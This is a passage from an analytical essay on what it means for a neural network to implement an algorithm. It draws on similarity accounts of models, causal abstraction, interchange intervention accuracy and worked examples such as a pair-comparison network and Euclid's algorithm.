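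Giere accepted that anything is similar to anything else in some respect and to some degree, so he required scientists to indicate, at least implicitly, which respects and degrees they mean. This requirement works best when they do this before looking for a match, because anyone who can choose the respects afterwards will always find one. Sutter and colleagues' proof about unrestricted alignment maps shows that this can happen with networks. Wu and colleagues searched only among rotations, so their search could have failed to find a good match.

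A critic may object that the word "similar" adds nothing once someone has named the respects. Saying that the Moon and its model have similar periods to within 0.2 percent just means that the two periods differ by no more than that. This is a fair criticism of similarity as a basic philosophical notion, but it does not undermine Giere's hypotheses. It helps anyone who wants them to be literally true, because what remains is an ordinary statement about the difference between two numbers.

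R. I. G. Hughes raised another difficulty in 1997. An ideal pendulum is an abstract object, so it has no length and never completes a swing, and it is unclear how it can resemble a real pendulum in length or period. Weisberg answers that a model is a mathematical object together with an interpretation, under which one of its numbers stands for a period. Critics doubt that interpreting a number as a period gives the object a period. One can avoid the dispute by making the hypothesis about the real system alone, for example that the Moon's period in days is within 0.2 percent of the number the formula gives. When the model is an algorithm and the target is a network, the alignment map provides the interpretation.

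### Weisberg's formula

Weisberg wanted to explain what overall similarity consists of. His main example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling built in the 1970s with dimes and nickels on a chessboard. Each coin represents a resident who prefers at least 30 percent of their neighbours to be of their own kind, and it moves to the nearest empty square if fewer are. Starting from a random arrangement, the coins end up in largely separate clusters. Weisberg asked how this model would relate to Philadelphia if it were part of the explanation for the city's racially clustered neighbourhoods. The model can reproduce the city's pattern of clusters, but real people don't all share one simple preference and Philadelphia is not a perfect grid. He concluded that the relation must be similarity, which comes in degrees.

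His measure builds on work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who held that the similarity of two things depends on the features they share and the features they don't. Weisberg divides features into attributes, which are a system's states and patterns, and mechanisms, which are the processes that generate them. Write $s$ for the number of features that the model and the target share, $x$ for the number that only the model has, and $y$ for the number that only the target has, with a subscript $a$ for attributes and $m$ for mechanisms. If every feature counts equally, the similarity of the model to the target is

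$$S = \frac{s_a + s_m}{s_a + s_m + x_a + x_m + y_a + y_m}$$

The numerator counts the shared features, and the denominator counts every listed feature that at least one of the two systems has. The result runs from 0, for no shared features, to 1, for a perfect match on the listed features.

Suppose that a researcher compares column addition with an imaginary network that adds two-digit numbers, and lists six features in advance:

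| Feature | Kind | Column addition | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer whenever the sum needs no carry | attribute | yes | yes |
| Last digit comes from the two last digits alone | mechanism | yes | yes |
| A stored carry raises the next digit by one | mechanism | yes | yes |
| Right answer whenever the sum needs a carry | attribute | yes | no |
| A second route estimates the size of the answer | mechanism | no | yes |
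| Stored answers for a few common sums | mechanism | no | yes |

The algorithm and the network share three features, one belongs only to the algorithm, and two belong only to the network. The similarity is

$$S = \frac{3}{3 + 1 + 2} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5$$

Weisberg's full formula gives each of the six terms its own weight. A researcher who wants to know whether the network contains the algorithm's steps, and doesn't mind if it contains others too, can give zero weight to features that only the network has. The similarity is then

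$$S = \frac{3}{3 + 1} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

Other purposes require other weights. In what Weisberg calls how-possibly modelling, the goal is to find a mechanism that could produce the target's attributes, whether or not it is the real one. Only attributes count, so the score is $1/(1+1)$, or 0.5. Another function gives some individual features more weight than others. If the carry counts double and the weights on the six terms are equal again, the score is 4/7, or about 0.57.

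These scores all describe the same network and algorithm. A statement such as "their similarity is 0.75" can be literally true, but only relative to a list of features and a set of weights. Weisberg accepts this, and thinks the choice of features depends on context and on a field's previous practice. Scientists can use background theory to decide which features matter most if the theory is rich enough, and otherwise they can reasonably disagree. Changing the list can affect a score as much as changing the weights. If the researcher split the algorithm's fourth feature into three kinds of sum that need a carry, and the network failed on all of them, the score of 3/6 would become 3/8. Similarly, the number of mistakes in Miller's weather example depended on the choice of words.

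### Parker's criticisms

The philosopher Wendy Parker published several criticisms of Weisberg's account in 2015. One, according to Khosrowi's *Getting Serious about Shared Features* (2018), was that Weisberg conflated three questions: what makes successful models successful, how models and targets are generally related, and what underlies scientists' judgments of similarity. Weisberg replied that he meant to address all three. But a formula that reconstructs scientists' judgments need not identify the similarities that a model must have to do its job. A researcher can't tell from the imaginary network's score of 0.75 whether column addition will predict its answers to new sums.

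Parker also questioned what it means to share a feature. Engineers built a scale model of San Francisco Bay to study its currents, and one relevant feature is the Froude number, which compares a flow's speed with the effect of gravity. If the model's number is close but not equal to the bay's, it seems natural to call the two similar, but in Weisberg's formula a feature is either shared or not. Weisberg answered that a feature can be a range, so that the model shares the feature if its Froude number is within 0.1 of the bay's. This makes the claim precise, but the score then depends on the range a scientist chooses. Suppose the feature for Alpaca is that swaps have the effect the algorithm predicts at least 80 percent of the time. Alpaca has this feature because its accuracy is 0.86, but it would not if the threshold were 90 percent.

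Khosrowi considers whether features must be identical, close enough or similar enough to count as shared, and finds problems with each answer. If they had to be identical, many successful models would have surprisingly low scores because of their idealizations. If they only had to be similar, the formula would explain similarity in terms of similarity.

Parker also objects that features may not contribute independently. If a model overestimates one quantity and underestimates another, the errors may cancel and leave its prediction accurate. Weisberg replied that the accurate prediction should then carry the weight, but he allowed that scientists may sometimes have to weigh features together. *Holistic Modeling* makes a related point with a biological model that links five properties of leaves, including nitrogen concentration and the rate of photosynthesis, by causal arrows. Biologists tested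 it by adjusting its free parameters until the correlations it predicted were as close as possible to the measured ones. If the remaining difference were due only to chance, its probability would be 0.45, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so they could accept the model. They judged the whole pattern at once instead of counting features. Neural network researchers also have measures of fit that don't require a list of features, such as interchange intervention accuracy.

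### Isomorphism and partial structures

A rival view is that a model represents its target by having the same structure. Two structures are isomorphic if their elements can be paired one to one so that elements of one stand in a relation exactly when their partners stand in the corresponding relation. For example, three people in a queue and three floors of a building are isomorphic with regard to order. Isomorphism is more exact than similarity and does not depend on weights. Weisberg objects that it is all or nothing, so it can't be used to say that a model fits fairly well or that a new version fits better.

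Newton da Costa and Steven French, among others, developed a more flexible version that uses partial structures. In a partial structure, a relation may definitely hold among some elements, definitely fail among others, and remain open for the rest. A partial isomorphism has to preserve only the definite cases. This works well for models that leave some aspects of a target unspecified, but it is less helpful for models that specify them incorrectly. The two-check algorithm gives a definite answer to every prompt, and Alpaca sometimes gives a different one. A defender could treat the algorithm's answers as open for the prompts where they differ, but this amounts to narrowing the domain to exclude the mismatches.

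Isomorphism is also too strict a condition for representing something at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any account of representation must allow for misrepresentation, since an inaccurate model of an atom is still a model of an atom. Khosrowi suggests that different relations suit different features. A network might carry out an algorithm's steps in exactly the right order while its intermediate values are only close to the algorithm's. Premise 1 of the argument from inexact match does not allow for such mixed cases.

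### A claim of implementation in Giere's form

"Alpaca implements the two-check algorithm" doesn't specify any respects, degrees or domain. A researcher who wants to explain how Alpaca reaches its answers could replace it with this hypothesis:

For prices from $0.00 to $9.99 and limits $2.50 to $7.50 apart, Alpaca is similar to the two-check algorithm in two respects. First, it gives the algorithm's answer to about 85 percent of prompts. Second, for some location in the network and some rotation of the activations there, about 86 percent of swaps like those Wu and colleagues tested have the effect the algorithm predicts.

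This hypothesis is either literally true or literally false. Alpaca's wrong answers don't refute it, because it allows for them. It would be false if, for example, new swaps of the same kind had the predicted effect only 60 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues' results are good evidence that it is true.

"Alpaca implements the two-check algorithm" seems to imply that Alpaca uses this method and not the midpoint procedure. The rewritten claim doesn't imply this. Wu and colleagues' results also support a hypothesis of the same form about the midpoint procedure, with about 70 percent accuracy for the swaps. Both hypotheses can be true, just as water can resemble both a continuous fluid and a collection of molecules. Anyone who wants to keep the word "implements" therefore has to explain how much similarity it requires and in which respects, or why implementation is something other than similarity.

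## What would it take for a network to implement an algorithm exactly?

Geiger and colleagues define implementation as causal abstraction rather than similarity. In its exact form, causal abstraction either holds or fails, but it can hold even when the network's weights are far from any ideal values.

### Exact transformation

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. In a network the variables are activations, and in column addition they are digits and carries. The network is the low-level model, $\mathcal{L}$, and the algorithm is the high-level model, $\mathcal{H}$. $\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L})$ is the list of all values produced by applying the network's rules in order. An intervention $i$ replaces some of the rules, usually with fixed values, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after that change. Supplying an input counts as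 an intervention on the input variables.

Comparing the two models requires two translations. One of them, $\tau$, turns a list of network values into a list of algorithm values. The other, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

$$\tau(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

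for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates. In words, someone who intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result must get the same values as someone who translates the intervention first and then carries it out in the algorithm. A single exception breaks the relation. The translations must also reach every possible value of the algorithm's variables, so an algorithm with a value that no network state stands for does not qualify.

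An intervention may edit the rule that determines a variable's value instead of replacing that rule with a fixed value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the example of fixing one digit of a number. If a variable would have been 482, fixing its tens digit at 5 makes it 452, and if it would have been 317, the same edit makes it 357. They allow sets of edits that behave like ordinary settings of variables, which means that edits to different things must have the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same thing must override the first. The digit edits meet both conditions, so one can treat each digit as a variable even though the model stores only the number as a whole.

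### Constructive abstraction

The definition of exact transformation specifies little about how to build the translations. In a constructive abstraction, each variable $X$ of the algorithm has its own group of network variables, $\Pi_X$, and the groups don't overlap. A map $\pi_X$ translates the values of the group into a value of $X$. The translation ignores any network variables that belong to no group. Together the maps determine a translation of values, $\tau_\pi$, and a translation of interventions, $\omega_\pi$. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if it is an exact transformation of the network under $(\tau_\pi, \omega_\pi)$.

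To align a network with a simpler model, a researcher drops some of the network's variables, merges groups of the others into single variables, and treats some of their values as equivalent. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment of this kind breaks down into these three operations. The simpler model must still predict the effects of interventions perfectly.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with their small hand-built network, which computes whether two pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs contain equal values or neither does. The algorithm has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. It sets $B_1$ to 1 if $A_1 = A_2$ and to 0 otherwise, sets $B_2$ the same way from $A_3$ and $A_4$, and outputs $C = 1$ if $B_1 = B_2$ and 0 otherwise.

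The network's first layer has four units. They compute $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$, $x_3 - x_4$ and $x_4 - x_3$, and replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The first two units add up to $p = |x_1 - x_2|$ and the other two to $q = |x_3 - x_4|$. The second layer computes $\mathsf{ReLU}(p - q)$, $\mathsf{ReLU}(q - p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output unit gives the first two of these a weight of 1 and the last two a weight $w$:

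$$y = \mathsf{ReLU}\big(|p - q| + w(p + q)\big)$$

The alignment assigns the first two units of the first layer to $B_1$ and the other two to $B_2$. Each variable is 1 if its two units are equal and 0 otherwise. The output $C$ is 1 if $y$ is zero and 0 if $y$ is positive. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

The published example gives $w$ as 0.99, which appears to be a sign error. When both pairs differ, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, so $y$ is 1.98 and the network wrongly answers 0. With $w = -0.99$, the sum is $-1.98$, which ReLU turns into 0, and the network answers correctly. *Causal Abstraction* also gives a formula for a larger version of the network, where the corresponding coefficient is $-(1 - \epsilon)$ for a small positive $\epsilon$, so the intended weight was almost certainly $-0.99$.

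How precise does the weight have to be? There are sixteen possible inputs, which fall into three cases:

| Case | Inputs | Correct $y$ | $w = -0.99$ | $w = -0.5$ | $w = 0$ | $w = -1.01$ | $w = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs match | 4 | zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one pair matches | 8 | positive | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Neither pair matches | 4 | zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |

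If only one pair matches, the sum inside ReLU is $1 + w$, which is positive when $w > -1$. If neither matches, the sum is $2w$, which ReLU turns into zero when $w \le 0$. The network therefore gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs whenever $-1 < w \le 0$. Changing the weight from $-0.99$ to $-0.5$ changes none of the answers, but changing it to $-1.01$ makes half of them wrong.

For the algorithm to be a constructive abstraction, the network must do more than give right answers, because the equation must also hold under interventions on the middle variables. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), neither pair matches and the first-layer activations are (1, 0, 0, 1). With $w = -0.99$, the output $y$ is 0, so the network's answer is 1. Now replace the first two activations with (0, 0), their values on an input whose first pair matches. Then $p$ is 0, $q$ is 1 and $y$ is 0.01, so the network's answer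 changes to 0. The algorithm's answer also changes from 1 to 0 when $B_1$ changes from 0 to 1 and $B_2$ stays at 0.

The same holds for every such swap. On any of the sixteen inputs, the two units in a group are (0, 0) if the pair matches and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if it doesn't. The later layers use only their sum, which is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. A swap therefore gives $p$ and $q$ the values they would have on some ordinary input, and the table shows that the network gives the correct output for every ordinary input. So for any weight greater than $-1$ and at most 0, the network implements the algorithm exactly.

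This is possible because the alignment map discards differences that don't matter to the algorithm. It translates (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the same value of $B_1$, and outputs of 0.01, 0.5 and 1 into the same answer. Similarly, a digital chip treats a range of voltages as a 1, so small fluctuations don't stop it from carrying out a program exactly.

Premise 1 of the argument from inexact match is that a claim of implementation is true only if the network matches the algorithm exactly. "Exactly" can therefore mean two things. If an exact match requires the network's numbers to equal some ideal numbers, the definition doesn't support the premise. If it requires the translated effects of interventions to agree without exception, the definition does support the premise, but inexact numbers are then no evidence for premise 2. To support premise 2, a critic has to find an intervention whose translated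 result is wrong.

### The domain of an exact match

Whether the network implements the algorithm exactly also depends on which states and inputs are considered. Suppose a researcher sets both units in the first group to 5, a state no input can produce. The units are equal, so the alignment map translates them as a match, but $p$ is then 10 and the later layers respond as if the pair differed. If the second pair matches, the algorithm outputs 1 and the network outputs 0. Geiger and colleagues avoid such cases by limiting constructive abstraction to interventions that put the network into states that actual inputs produce.

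Widening the range of inputs can break the match too. If the inputs can be any numbers, two pairs that both differ may differ by unequal amounts. Take the pairs (4, 0) and (1, 0), for which $p$ is 4 and $q$ is 1. The right value of $y$ is zero. With $w = -0.5$ the sum is $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$, so the network gets this input wrong, while with $w = -0.99$ it is $3 - 4.95$, which becomes zero. In general, for a negative weight above $-1$, the network is right about two mismatched pairs only if the larger difference is at most

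$$\frac{1 + |w|}{1 - |w|}$$

times the smaller one. This limit is 3 for a weight of $-0.5$ and 199 for a weight of $-0.99$. Both networks implement the algorithm exactly on zeros and ones, and neither does so on all numbers.

### Abstraction after translation

Training rarely produces a network as tidy as this one. A trained network often spreads each piece of information over many units, and the same units carry several pieces at once, so no grouping of units separates the pieces. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of a model that receives two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, rotates them by 20 degrees, and then computes whether both are 1. After the rotation, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) become roughly (0.94, −0.34), (0.34, 0.94) and (1.28, 0.60). Each new number depends on both bits, so changing the first bit of (1, 1) to 0 after the rotation requires changing both numbers,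 from (1.28, 0.60) to (0.34, 0.94).

Rotating the numbers back gives variables that each hold one bit. A change of variables like this one is a translation if it is one-to-one, so that it loses no information. Write $\tau(\mathcal{L})$ for the network in the new variables, and $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of translations that a researcher is willing to allow, such as all rotations. Geiger and colleagues then define implementation:

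$$\mathcal{L} \text{ implements } \mathcal{H} \text{ relative to } \mathcal{C} \iff \mathcal{H} \text{ is a constructive abstraction of } \tau(\mathcal{L}) \text{ for some } \tau \in \mathcal{C}$$

The researcher first describes the network's state in new coordinates and then groups and simplifies those coordinates. The algorithm must predict the effects of interventions on the simplified network.

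The set $\mathcal{C}$ matters a great deal. Consider a circuit for the pair-comparison task with two middle variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else uses it. $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. The circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but the second pair matches exactly when $D_1 = D_2$. A one-to-one translation based on this fact makes the circuit match the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$ exactly.

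However, the interventions correspond in an odd way. Setting $B_1$ to 0 in the algorithm corresponds to setting $D_1$ to 0 in the circuit and also replacing the rule for $D_2$ with one that reports whether the second pair differs. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that such a circuit doesn't really implement the algorithm, but they are inclined to count it as an implementation that makes for a poor explanation. Someone who disagrees can leave this translation out of $\mathcal{C}$, and Sutter and colleagues' proof shows that some limit on $\mathcal{C}$ is necessary in any case.

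The definition has already had some success with trained networks, even when only rotations are allowed. An earlier study by Geiger and others found no way to group the units of a network trained on the pair-comparison task into $B_1$ and $B_2$ directly, but found that rotating one layer was enough. *Causal Abstraction* describes the algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the rotated network. If so, at least one trained network is an exception to premise 2. The evidence comes from sampled interventions, so it can't rule out rare cases where the network departs from the algorithm.

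### Compiled and extracted programs

One way to get an exact match is to start with the program. RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a programming language whose basic operations correspond to those of a transformer. For each position in a sequence, one operation selects the positions to read from, and another averages the values there. If the sequence is 10, 20, 30 and the third position reads from the first two, the third position receives 15. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a RASP program into transformer weights. Attention heads select and average, and the layers between them handle calculations that involve only one position.

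According to Sun and Toneva, the resulting networks often have more layers than they need. They also have unusually long lists of activations, because many of the program's variables need their own directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to shorten the lists with a learned compression, but the compressed networks largely stopped following the program at individual layers.

Sun and Toneva made their 600 list-checking networks from compiled networks. To get more ordinary weights, they trained the variants with a softened form of the abstraction condition in the training objective. Their reported accuracies allow for some errors, and a network that gets even one list wrong doesn't match its procedure exactly on the whole task. Roy and Karmakar's transformer, whose weights they set by hand, comes closer to an exact match.

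Extraction starts with a trained network and derives a program from it. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) does this for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state after each. The method tries to express these states as whole numbers or bits, which turns the network into a machine with a finite number of states. It then searches for simple formulas that describe how one state leads to the next, and writes them as a Python program. The method solved 32 of 62 test tasks.

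These results suggest that training can produce an exact match, at least for small networks and simple tasks. But a correct program doesn't prove that the network implements it exactly. The network might make errors on inputs that the program handles, or drift between the clusters of states that the method treats as whole numbers. To rule this out, a researcher has to check that every state in the domain leads to a state with the right translation.

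### Finite precision

Computers store activations and weights with limited precision, which can prevent an exact match. The result that any weight above $-1$ works in the pair-comparison network assumes exact arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, a weight of $-0.9999999999$ rounds to $-1$, and the network then wrongly outputs zero when only one pair matches. The format also cannot distinguish some large inputs, such as 16,777,216 and 16,777,217, so a network that uses it will treat them as equal whatever its weights are.

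Rounding can also make a match exact. Standard transformers calculate attention with a formula called softmax, which gives every position a weight above zero, so in exact arithmetic they can only approach RASP's all-or-nothing selection. But if one position's score is more than about 104 below the highest score, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its weight to exactly zero.

Another limit is the range of inputs. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but a network with limited input length and precision can handle only finitely many sums. The claim that it implements column addition is therefore false for all whole numbers taken together, though it may be literally true for numbers of up to twenty digits. Conventional software has the same limit. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) mentions a saying of the compiler expert Gerhard Goos that "every compiler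 is almost always wrong", because it works correctly on only finitely many programs. It is more natural to read claims about computers and networks as restricted to inputs they can hold, since few people would conclude that no computer has ever run an algorithm.

### When are two algorithms the same?

An exact match is always with a particular causal model, but researchers usually name an algorithm, and people can disagree about which causal models are versions of it. The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition that would settle whether two programs express the same algorithm or different algorithms for the same function. Several people have proposed answers.

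Yiannis Moschovakis argued in 2001 that an algorithm is a mathematical object given by a system of recursive definitions, and that machines implement it. Mergesort, for example, sorts a list by sorting each half and merging the results. On this view, which half a machine sorts first is a detail of the implementation.

Yuri Gurevich described step-by-step algorithms by their possible states, their initial states and a rule that takes each state to the next. He counted two algorithms as equivalent if they share all three. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) extends this approach to algorithms that exchange information with their surroundings, which need a looser condition for equivalence. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) instead defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of a program's run. By this definition, two differently written programs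 that return a true-or-false value unchanged express the same algorithm.

Blass and colleagues, including Gurevich, argue that no definition can do what Shore wanted. Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18, it goes through (48, 18), (18, 12) and (12, 6) to reach the answer, 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so it goes through (48, 18), (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6). A third version uses the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. The nearest multiple of 18 to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, so this version goes straight from (48, 18) to (18, 6).

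Mathematicians call all three versions Euclid's algorithm, but they take different numbers of steps, and a child who can subtract but not divide can carry out only the subtraction version. In some low-level languages, the simplest way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions may become the same program.

Blass and colleagues think that whether two methods count as the same algorithm depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. To compute $f(g(x))$, a computer can store all of $g(x)$ before starting on $f$, or it can recompute each character of $g(x)$ whenever $f$ needs it. The second method saves memory but takes longer. Someone with little memory will regard these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of memory and time may regard the difference as a detail.

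Even for one person with one purpose, a series of changes that each seem to preserve an algorithm may together produce a different one. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing an element, called the pivot, and separating the smaller elements from the larger ones. Some versions use the median of three elements as the first pivot. Using five elements instead of three hardly seems to make a new algorithm, and neither does using seven instead of five. But if one continues until the median is that of the whole list, finding the first pivot is almost as hard as sorting the list, and the result no longer looks like quicksort. Noson Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, also regards sameness as subjective. He describes a range of possible answers, from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that do the same thing as expressing the same algorithm.

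A claim about a network can still be exact. Geiger and colleagues define implementation as a relation between a network and a stated causal model, so a researcher can say that a network implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm without deciding whether the division version is the same algorithm. The claim "this network implements Euclid's algorithm" is less definite. It is clearly true if the network implements any version that everyone accepts and clearly false if the network uses an unrelated method, but in other cases its truth may depend on what the speaker means by the name.

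Sun and Toneva's score for their list-checking networks is meant to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it. They count two algorithms as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. They make a variant of the first network by altering parts that don't affect its answers, then measure whether the variant's activations are closer to the original's or to the second network's. Closeness here is how well a linear formula can convert one set of activations into the other. They repeat this many times, making variants of both networks. The score is 0 if the variants are always closer to their own originals, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, as one would expect when nothing distinguishes the two networks.

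They also tried this on pretrained language models. The models had to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, with "Mary" as the right answer. Earlier studies had found that models in the GPT-2 family solve this with one mechanism and models in the Pythia family with another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This suggests that the test can detect large differences, but the problem that Blass and colleagues raised remains, because the level of detail at which the test compares two networks depends on which parts the researcher alters to make the variants.

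### Coarser descriptions

Any exact match remains exact when a researcher moves to a coarser model, provided that the coarser model is an exact transformation of the finer one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues demonstrate this simplification with bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. On the list 3, 2, 1, the first pass produces 2, 1, 3 and the second produces 1, 2, 3.

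The full causal model of bubble sort has a variable for every comparison and every value carried along the list. Dropping those variables leaves only the list after each pass. Merging the variables for each position across passes gives that position's history, which for the first position is 2, then 1, and 1 from then on. Merging all histories with the same final value leaves only the sorted list. Each description is accurate, but the last one no longer distinguishes bubble sort from mergesort or any other sorting algorithm.

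Sun and Toneva prove a general version of this point. If two networks compute the same function and researchers may choose any level of description, the networks match exactly at the level that contains only the input and the output. For the pair-comparison task, this description fits the network with any weight above $-1$ and up to 0. It also fits the odd circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$ without any translation, and a table that lists the sixteen answers.

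Interpretive compression measures the detail a description loses as the greatest distance between the activations of any two networks that fit it. If the description is the complete network and only one alignment is allowed, a single network fits and the distance is zero. If the description contains only the input and output, every network that computes the function fits, and the distance is as large as it can be. Useful claims of implementation lie between these extremes. For example, a claim that a network sorts by swapping neighbours is easier to satisfy exactly than one that specifies every comparison, but it still rules out mergesort.

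A coarser description can't make every approximate match exact. Dropping or merging Alpaca's internal variables, for example, doesn't change its wrong answers to price prompts. In this respect, Alpaca is more like the pair-comparison network with a weight of $-1.01$ than the one with $-0.5$. The only coarser description of the output would merge "Yes" and "No", and the resulting model would predict only that Alpaca answers.

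## How is inexact implementation measured?

A researcher who thinks the two-check algorithm describes Alpaca well despite Alpaca's wrong answers has to say how closely the two agree. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, loosens the exact definition to give a general way of measuring this agreement. Many of the scores that interpretability researchers report are special cases of it.

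### Approximate transformation

An exact transformation requires the network's translated result to equal the algorithm's after every intervention. An approximate transformation allows the two results to differ. To measure the difference, a researcher chooses:

1. a similarity function, $\mathsf{Sim}$, which gives a number for how alike the two results are
2. a probability distribution, $P$, which sets how much each intervention counts
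3. a statistic, $\mathbb{S}$, such as the average, which combines the numbers for different interventions into one
4. a cutoff, $\eta$, for the combined number

In the notation used for exact transformation, the combined number is

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathsf{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

The algorithm is an $\eta$-approximate abstraction of the network if this number is above $\eta$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call $\mathsf{Sim}$ a distance, but this definition works only if a higher number means greater similarity. For a true distance, the number would have to be below $\eta$.

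Their example compares ordinary addition with a coarser model that adds only multiples of ten. The translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, ordinary addition gives 37, which rounds down to 30, and the coarser model also gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 25, ordinary addition gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the coarser model still gives 30. The results agree unless the last digits add up to 10 or more, in which case they differ by 10. This happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, so the average difference is 4.5 if all combinations are equally likely.

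Other measures give a different impression of the same two models. Their outputs are identical for 55 percent of sums and never differ by more than 10. The relative error is a third for 15 + 15, where the coarser model gives 20 instead of 30, but only about 0.001 percent for sums near a million.

Giere required anyone claiming that two things are similar to specify in what respects and to what degree, and these four choices do so. The similarity function and the two translations determine which features of the network and the algorithm a researcher compares. The statistic and the cutoff set the degree. The distribution determines which interventions the claim covers, because an intervention with no chance of being tested can't affect the result. Once a researcher has stated these choices, "the algorithm is a 0.85-approximate abstraction of the network" is literally true or false.

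Researchers have to choose the cutoff, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say the choice depends on the situation, and they suggest that for safety reasons people may need a perfectly faithful interpretation on some inputs and a less faithful one on others. On the published figures, the two-check algorithm is an approximate abstraction of Alpaca at a cutoff of 0.85 but not at 0.9.

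### Interchange intervention accuracy

The interchange intervention accuracy that Wu and colleagues reported for Alpaca is one version of this measure. The similarity function returns 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 if they don't, the interventions are swaps of internal states between inputs, and the statistic is the average:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{i \sim P}\big[\text{the network's translated output under } i = \text{the algorithm's output under } \omega(i)\big]$$

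The general definition lets a researcher compare every variable of the algorithm after a swap, but interchange intervention accuracy compares only the outputs. A network can therefore score well even if a swap disturbs another internal variable that should stay the same under the algorithm, as long as the final output is correct.

If each input is swapped only with itself, nothing changes inside the network, and the score is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. This score gives no evidence about how the network computes its outputs. LIME, a popular technique that fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one chosen input, has the same limitation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that LIME's measure of fidelity is also a kind of approximate transformation, but it tests only inputs and outputs.

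Even a score based on real swaps needs a baseline. Suppose a variable is true on half of the inputs and false on the other half, and the algorithm's answer changes whenever the variable does. When a researcher swaps the variable's value between two randomly chosen inputs, the value and the algorithm's answer both stay the same half of the time. A network that always gives the right answer but doesn't respond to the swap would therefore score 0.5. If a second network succeeds on all the swaps that should change nothing and scores 0.86 overall, it succeeds on only 72 percent of the swaps that should change the answer, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.72 = 0.86$. A researcher can avoid this problem by giving more weight to swaps that should change the answer, or by reporting the two kinds separately.

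For small systems, a program can run every swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues hand-built a version of the pair-comparison network in which each of the four inputs is one of three shapes instead of a zero or one. It has $3^4 = 81$ possible inputs, so there are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ ways to swap one of its two middle variables and $81^3 = 531{,}441$ ways to swap both from separate inputs. They confirmed in code that the network matches the algorithm. A language model has far too many possible prompts for this, so its score is an estimate from a sample.

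### Averages and worst cases

An average doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose two networks add two digits from 0 to 9, which gives 100 possible ordered pairs. The first gives an answer that is one too high for six scattered pairs, such as 0 + 3 and 6 + 8. The second answers 15 whenever the sum is 16 or more, which also happens for six pairs, so both networks are 94% accurate.

| | Scattered errors | Errors on large sums |
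|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all 100 pairs | 94% | 94% |
| Average error, all 100 pairs | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Largest error, all 100 pairs | 1 | 3 |
| Right answers, digits 0 to 7 | 93.75% | 100% |
| Right answers, digits 5 to 9 | 96% | 76% |

Both networks score 94 percent, so reporting only that score leaves out how they differ. The claim that a network correctly adds any two digits from 0 to 7 is literally true of the second network but false of the first, which gets four of those 64 pairs wrong. On digits from 5 to 9, however, the first network does much better than the second.

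These figures describe only outputs, but when swaps of internal states fail, the failures can likewise be spread over the whole domain or confined to one region that a researcher can describe and exclude.

In *Approximate Causal Abstractions* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed a measure that takes the largest distance instead of the average. With $d$ for the distance, the algorithm is an approximate abstraction of the network to within $\alpha$ if

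$$\max_i\ d\big(\tau(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big) \le \alpha$$

On all 100 pairs, the first digit network is within 1 of correct addition and the second is within 3. This measure doesn't require a probability distribution, and many successes can't hide a rare failure, so it is the better choice for someone who needs to rely on every answer.

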